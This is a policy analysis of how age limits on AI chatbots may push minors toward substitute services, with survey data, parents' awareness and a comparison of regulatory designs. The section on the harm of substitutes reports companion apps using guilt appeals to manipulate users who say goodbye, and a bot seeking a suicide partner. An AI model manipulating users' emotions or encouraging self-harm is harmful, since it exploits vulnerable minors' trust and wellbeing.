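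Programmers could have switched to GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code as they type, which kept working throughout. To test whether they did, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in languages that it didn't. Output fell by 5.2% in the supported languages and by 8.5% in the others. The researchers saw no sign of switching in this, because the two figures are too imprecise to tell apart. But the smaller fall in the supported languages is what switching would produce, so the test leaves the question open.

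The Italian case is good evidence that people react to a block within days, but it probably understates how easily a minor could now switch to another chatbot. Italians had few alternatives in April 2023, and a teenager today has dozens. Many employers forbid VPNs on their computers, as Kreitmeir and Raschky note, but a teenager usually has their own phone. Programmers can also write code by hand, so they may have less need of a replacement than a teenager who uses a companion chatbot.

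### What parents know about chatbots

Restricting other products could also push children towards chatbots. Australian children's use of AI chatbots did not change measurably after the under-16 social media rules began, but this is only weak evidence against such a shift, because social media use fell by only about four percentage points. If half of the children who stopped had taken up a chatbot, the share using one would have risen by two points, a change that could easily go undetected in a survey of 803 children.

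Australian parents were as aware of their children's chatbot use after the rules as before, but that doesn't mean they knew what their children used chatbots for. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) compared what parents and teenagers write about AI companions on Reddit. Of the 1,628 relevant posts it found from January 2023 to July 2026, 1,489 came from forums for teenagers and 139 from forums for parents.

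| What the post mentions | Teenagers | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| A companion app by name | 49% | 24% |
| A general assistant by name | 20% | 22% |
| Use for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Romantic or sexual use | 25% | 36% |
| Sexual or unsuitable content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment or dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |

Parents named companion apps about half as often as teenagers did, but named general assistants about equally often. The parents' figure for companion apps, 24% of 139 posts, has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Parents also used general terms more often than teenagers did, so some may know which app their child uses but just write "a chatbot".

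Berkane and colleagues attribute the pattern to what parents can notice from outside the conversation. Parents can see the lost sleep that follows hours of late-night chat, so they worry about dependence almost as much as teenagers do. Sexual messages stand out when a parent reads the log. A complaint about a friend leaves no such sign and looks like any other conversation, so parents tend to miss emotional support.

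The explanation is plausible, but the children's ages may be a simpler explanation for part of the difference. Many parents on these forums have young children, and several of the benefits they describe concern a five-year-old or a child who adores Alexa. Fewer young children turn to a chatbot for comfort after a quarrel with a friend, so their parents have less of this use to notice. The study also didn't match parents with their own children. It probably overstates how much parents know, since parents who don't know that their child uses an AI companion wouldn't post about it.

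The posts date from before and after Character.AI's restriction, but the published counts of which apps people named combine the whole period, so they can't show whether teenagers moved to other apps. Berkane and colleagues plan to release the posts' identifiers, which would let others compare posts from before and after November 2025. That comparison would still cover only what teenagers write about, and a teenager who had found a way back into Character.AI might prefer not to mention it.

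If many teenagers did move from Character.AI to ChatGPT and kept confiding in it, their parents would be more likely to recognise the product, since ChatGPT is the one parents name most. But parents might be less likely to suspect how their children were using it, because they often think of general assistants as homework tools.

Most of the parents who described doing something about AI companions had restricted access (39% of all parents' posts) or monitored their child's use (37%). Parents had discussed the rules or the risks in 32% of posts, and had used the chatbot together with the child in 3%. New York's ban on messages that encourage secrecy may help parents who read the logs, but they could still miss a problem in a conversation that looks harmless.

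## Do the older findings apply to age limits on AI?

Nobody has yet measured how an age limit changes the total time minors spend with chatbots, so any forecast has to rely partly on what happened with other products. Two common forecasts contradict each other.

The pessimistic forecast is that limits will only move minors elsewhere. Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025) applies the evidence on adult websites to AI and warns that age checks could drive children to the products with the least protection. The argument has four premises:

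- Close substitutes exist for the restricted chatbots.
- Minors can reach them easily.
- Enough minors want a chatbot badly enough to move.
- The substitutes are more harmful.

The optimistic forecast is that limits will work roughly as the American drinking age did, which reduced drinking and deaths although many teenagers got round it. It also has four premises:

- A few suppliers account for most use, so a government can supervise them.
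- Suppliers check ages at the point of sale.
- Even a small effort deters casual users.
- Social norms follow the law.

Most of these premises are true of some uses of chatbots and false of others.

### Suppliers within a teenager's reach

General assistants come from a handful of companies. In a Pew survey from late 2025, 59% of American teenagers had used ChatGPT, 23% Gemini, 20% Meta AI, 14% Copilot and 3% Claude, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*. A regulator supervising these five companies would probably cover most of teenagers' use of assistants.

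A young smoker depends on the shops nearby, but a teenager with a browser can reach every companion app. AIAL, an AI research lab in Dublin, cites a count of 16 such apps in 2022 and at least 337 by July 2025. DiFranza argued that refusals to sell tobacco to minors matter only once very few willing sellers are left. If the same is true of companion apps, a regulator would have to get far more sellers to refuse minors than a tobacco regulator does in any one area.

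Teenagers still have to find the small apps. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) describes teenagers asking on Reddit for alternatives after Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s, and developers recruiting them there. One such site, Seewa AI, had nearly 400 users, and another, OpenCharacter, had 100,000, half a percent of Character.AI's 20 million monthly users. These are the developers' own figures, and dozens of similar sites exist, but the numbers suggest that any large movement went to bigger services.

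Regulators can sometimes reach suppliers abroad. In October 2025 eSafety sent legal notices to four companion services, none of which had meaningful age checks. Character.AI then introduced checks in Australia and removed chat for under-18s, Chub AI withdrew from the country, Chai ended free chat, and Nomi promised further checks. That is a good result from four notices, but hundreds of services received none. Australians might also still be able to reach Chub AI through a VPN.

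Cost is another obstacle that hardly existed with adult websites. Suppliers pay for computing every time a chatbot replies, so many limit free use. Seewa AI allows ten free messages a day and then charges $12.49 or $24.99 a month. A 14-year-old may have no bank card, and a parent may notice the charge. But HereHaven, which also recruited Character.AI's former users, offers unlimited free messages.

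### Open models, assistants and schoolwork

Tech Policy Press also worries about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without going through a company. Events in China give some idea of how practical running one is. Rules that took effect there on 15 July 2026 ban virtual partners and relatives for minors, and several large providers restricted or closed user-created characters during the transition. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 89 posts on the social network RedNote about the changes, with some 3,400 comments and replies.

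Some users moved their characters to other services, and some tried to run a model themselves. One person who was advised to rebuild a companion at home said they didn't own a computer. Another had a working setup but found it hard to reproduce the companion's emotional tone. The study doesn't give users' ages, and people who post about losing a companion are probably more determined than most. If they struggled, few 14-year-olds are likely to run their own model.

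Minors don't need to run open-weight models themselves, because small sites can do it for them. OpenCharacter let users connect open models without safety guardrails, and its developer said these models would "pretty much say anything". Open-weight models therefore matter mainly because they make it cheap to start an unfiltered service. A regulator can still pursue whoever runs the service, although that may be a single person.

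The most important substitute for a companion app is probably a general assistant. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a survey of 5,500 American pupils aged 9 to 17 by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity. Nearly two-thirds used chatbots for schoolwork and also turned to them for company or when they felt stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that of 1,458 teenagers surveyed, 54% had used a chatbot for schoolwork but only 12% for emotional support or advice. The JED question was broader, which may explain much of the gap.

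In eSafety's survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, 79% had used an assistant or a companion, but only 8% had used a companion. A limit that covers only companion apps would not affect most chatbot use. Some chatbots are also built into other apps. A survey cited in *AI as Entertainment* (2026) found that My AI, which is part of Snapchat, was the third most common chatbot among British 9- to 12-year-olds.

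AI assistants are harder to restrict than any product discussed so far because minors use them for schoolwork. About half of the teenagers in the Pew survey found chatbots at least somewhat helpful for schoolwork, and one in ten did all or most of their schoolwork with them. Barring minors from assistants would take that help away, but exempting assistants would leave minors with access to the closest substitute for a companion chatbot.

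### Casual users, attached users and their friends

Most young users don't seem very attached to chatbots. Common Sense Media's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) surveyed 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. Only 11% of the teenagers who used AI said they enjoyed it a lot. When asked which one platform they couldn't live without, 4% of young people chose ChatGPT and 32% of teenagers chose YouTube.

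This supports the premise that a little effort deters casual users, at least when they use a chatbot for fun. But pupils with an essay due may want a chatbot even if they don't enjoy using it, and someone who doesn't care much about ChatGPT can easily switch to Gemini instead of stopping.

EMARKETER's *Inside the genAI traffic pattern that's causing ChatGPT to lose out* (2026) uses web traffic to argue that people already move freely between assistants. Claude received 2.1% of the visits people made straight after leaving ChatGPT over six months, and 3.2% in the latest month. This is weak evidence of switching because the share is small and the same person may use both.

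Teenagers attached to one character are in the opposite position. In both Yuan and colleagues' study and Namvarpour and colleagues' collection of Reddit posts, some users copied a character to another service and found it no longer felt like the same companion. One Reddit poster used an AI coding tool to build a replacement platform because they couldn't bear to wait for access to return. Substitutes are poor for this group, so they may be more likely to evade the limit than to switch, or may feel the loss more.

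Chatbot use probably doesn't depend on friends in the way social media use does. This is an inference from how the products work, as no study seems to have asked teenagers how many of their friends would have to give up chatbots before they would. A chatbot works just as well if nobody else in the class uses it, so a teenager can stop without losing touch with anyone. An age limit on chatbots should therefore be easier to obey than Australia's social media rules. But switching to another chatbot is also easier than switching to another social network, because a new network is of little use until friends join.

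Friends may still matter in smaller ways. Blake and colleagues note that young people share characters and funny conversations on TikTok. In the Pew survey, 59% of teenagers thought pupils at their school cheated with AI at least somewhat often. A pupil who believes this may be afraid to be the only one giving up chatbots, and would feel less pressure to keep using them if most classmates had to stop too.

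### Age checks and norms

The most popular chatbots already have a minimum age of 13, but they mostly rely on users to state their own age. In the Common Sense Media survey, 36% of 9-year-olds and 55% of 11-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion. Some may have done so with a parent, but an age limit without checks keeps out few children. These figures don't show what real age checks would achieve.

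A chatbot company could in principle check ages better than a shop can, because a user who mentions a maths test and a strict mother reveals more about their age than a shop assistant can tell from a customer's face. Inferring age from conversations is also the only approach that might detect when an account passes from an adult to a child, according to *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*. However, it requires the company to analyse private conversations. At present, providers' own rules against child users take effect only once a provider actually knows the user's age, according to *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026).

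The argument about norms depends partly on timing. After Babel, psychologist Jonathan Haidt's newsletter, argues that social media is now so embedded in children's lives that it is very hard to remove. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids*, report that child-safety advocates have the same concern about AI and want governments to act sooner than they did on social media.

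Chatbots are newer, but nearly three-quarters of American children have used one by the age of 13. More teenagers expect AI to affect their own lives positively (36%) than negatively (15%). A norm against AI companions for children seems achievable because many adults already find the idea unsettling, but a norm against chatbots in general seems unlikely while many children use them for schoolwork.

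### How much worse the substitutes would have to be

There is good evidence that some substitutes are worse. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found a popular bot that was looking for a "perfect suicide partner", and sites where users only had to tick a box to prove their age. Seewa AI told users their conversations were encrypted, but its developer could read all of them.

But the larger apps are not safe to begin with. A Harvard study of 1,200 goodbyes on the six most-downloaded companion apps, including Character.AI, found emotional manipulation, such as appeals to guilt, in 37.4% of the replies. Teenagers who leave companion apps for a general assistant may also end up somewhere safer. In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds with stronger protections around self-harm and romantic or sexual chat, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny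 After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'* (2026).

The break-even reasoning for adult websites also works here. Of the hours that an age limit removes from the restricted chatbots, a share *m* moves to substitutes, where each hour does *h* times as much harm, and the rest stops. Harm falls if *m* × *h* is below 1. In the American data on adult websites, *m* was about a half. No one has measured *m* or *h* for chatbots, so the table uses a wide range of values. It shows the change in harm as a percentage of the harm those hours did before.

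| Share that moves (*m*) | Half as harmful (*h* = 0.5) | Equally harmful (*h* = 1) | Twice as harmful (*h* = 2) | Five times as harmful (*h* = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −90% | −80% | −60% | 0% |
| 50% | −75% | −50% | 0% | +150% |
| 80% | −60% | −20% | +60% | +300% |

An age limit can increase total harm even if only a small share of the hours that move go to very harmful sites. Suppose nine out of ten of those hours go to an ordinary assistant that does 0.8 times as much harm per hour as the restricted one, and the tenth goes to an unfiltered site that does ten times as much. The average *h* is then 1.72, and the limit increases total harm if more than 58% of hours move. If they all went to the ordinary assistant, the limit would reduce harm however many moved. Regulators might therefore reduce harm more by closing the worst small sites than by stopping teenagers from switching between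 large ones.

As with adult websites, the break-even point is lower if evasion makes the remaining use more harmful. The table leaves out this effect and any benefit that minors lose. The lost benefit matters more for assistants than for adult websites.

### Five designs and the routes round them

The table shows the displacement each design seems most likely to lead to. All the entries are inferences from the older cases and from how chatbots work.

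| Design | Where minors would probably go | What it asks of adults |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on companions for under-18s | Adults' accounts, false ages, small companion sites, assistants | Everyone proves their age |
| Limits on features | Apps that keep the missing features | Perhaps an age check to switch them on |
| Teen version with parental controls | The adult version, under a false age | A check for adults the company mistakes for minors |
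| Time limits | A second chatbot when the time runs out | Little, unless the company can't tell who is a minor |
| Duties on app stores and devices | Websites, shared phones, devices set up as an adult's | One check per device, or none if parents set the age |

The best argument for a ban on AI companions is that some harm may come from companionship itself. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) distinguishes three sources of harm: missing safeguards, addictive design and disrupted social skills. Better safeguards deal with the first, but even a companion that never said anything harmful could take up the hours in which a 13-year-old would have learned to get on with other people. A ban is also easy for parents to explain.

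ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, objects in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* that many children use AI companions for advice or to practise social skills, and that the Senate bill gives parents no way to consent. The age check also burdens adults. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* cites estimates that 11% of American adults and 60% of 15- to 19-year-olds have no driving licence or similar photo identification, so many 18- and 19-year-olds could lose access to something they may legally use.

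It is also unclear how much a ban would improve mental health. In the JED survey, pupils who turned to AI when distressed reported worse mental health, but this could be because unhappy pupils go to AI for help. The psychologist Anne Maheux told NPR that the link may run both ways. If so, a ban would remove a cause of harm for some children and a source of comfort for others.

Extending a ban to assistants would further weaken the case for it. Suppose a group spends 100 hours with chatbots. Twenty are with companions and do one unit of harm each, while the other 80 are spent on homework and do a quarter of a unit of good each. Ending only the companion hours would prevent 20 units of harm, but ending all 100 hours would also remove 20 units of good, leaving no net gain.

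Limits on features probably cause the least displacement. A pupil who wants help with algebra has no reason to lie about their age if the only difference in a minor's account is that the chatbot won't claim to love them. Those pupils stay on accounts that the company recognises as minors', where protections apply. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by a Virginia legislative commission, also recommends regulating design features instead of content.

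The weakness of withholding features is that the teenagers who leave will be those who most wanted those features, and they are likely to look for apps that still offer them. Total use could barely change while the few most vulnerable teenagers end up on worse apps. Companies also can't guarantee the result, because a chatbot writes each reply anew and no filter catches everything.

**Teen versions** keep the useful help and give parents some control. A US Senate bill, the CHATBOT Act, would let parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings and switch off rewards and notifications (Ambrose, 2026, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*). But parents can't manage an account they don't know about. In the Pew survey, 64% of teenagers said they used chatbots, while only about half of parents said their teenager did. Torney (2025), testifying to the Senate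 for Common Sense Media, said only 37% of teenage users' parents were aware. Minors may also leave a teen version if they see it as inferior, according to Tech Policy Press. And a version for 13- to 17-year-olds does not help the many younger children who already use chatbots.

A **time limit** suits people who worry more about lost sleep or neglected friends than about what a chatbot writes. As with games, it also gives children a reason to keep an account in their own name. But if each company limits only its own chatbot, a child can use up two hours on one and then open another, so the limit has to cover the whole device. A time limit also restricts revision as much as late-night role-play.

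A loose limit may affect few children. In the Common Sense Media survey, young people who had used AI the day before spent about an hour on it. Before ending open-ended chat, Character.AI introduced a two-hour cap that it planned to lower week by week (Fortune, 2025). The initial cap would not have affected someone who used AI for an hour. A very tight limit would probably push children onto their parents' accounts, as seems to have happened with games in China. Ambrose opposes time limits set by law but supports letting parents set them, which at least allows for differences between children.

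Placing duties only on app stores would leave websites uncovered. When SpicyChat, a companion service, lost its place in Apple's App Store, users could still reach the same characters through its website, and their complaints were about convenience, according to Do and colleagues. A device that sends an age signal to websites as well as apps would close that gap for services that respect the signal, and a VPN wouldn't get round it.

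Ambrose proposes a "child flag" that parents can switch on, so adults would not have to prove their age. But a child whose parents never switch it on gets no protection, and those may be the children who need it most. Making every device check its owner's age would cover them, though a child could still use an adult's phone, and a device can send a false signal. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* also warns that strict requirements could shut out open-source operating systems. A cryptographic proof of age would be harder to fake and, if well designed, could reveal only that the user is old enough, but it is much more complicated to build.

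### Data to collect before a rule starts

JCOTS recommends that legislators review the effects of such laws after passing them, but a review needs figures on teenagers' chatbot use collected before the law takes effect. In New York, that means before 1 January 2027. Ideally, the figures would also come from before the publicity, unlike those from Australia's first survey.

The most useful figures would be:

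- total time on all chatbots, measured on children's devices or in surveys, with separate figures for services the rule covers, services it doesn't cover and chatbots inside other apps;
- what the time is for, because the same app may serve for homework at five o'clock and for company at midnight;
- the ages stated on accounts and any later changes to them, since a jump in users who "turn 18" just before the rule starts would reveal evasion;
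- matched answers from parents and their own children about which chatbots the child uses and why;
- sleep, school attendance and mental health for the same children, including some aged 17 whom researchers can follow past 18.

The sample needs extra teenagers who use companion chatbots. If 9% of teenagers have used Character.AI, a survey of 1,000 would include about 90 users, and if a third of them stopped, the result would depend on 30 people. The researchers should also ask companies which version of each chatbot they will offer in other states. If a company applies New York's limits nationwide, teenagers in New Jersey can no longer serve as a comparison, and a difference-in-differences study would find no effect even if the law had changed chatbots everywhere.
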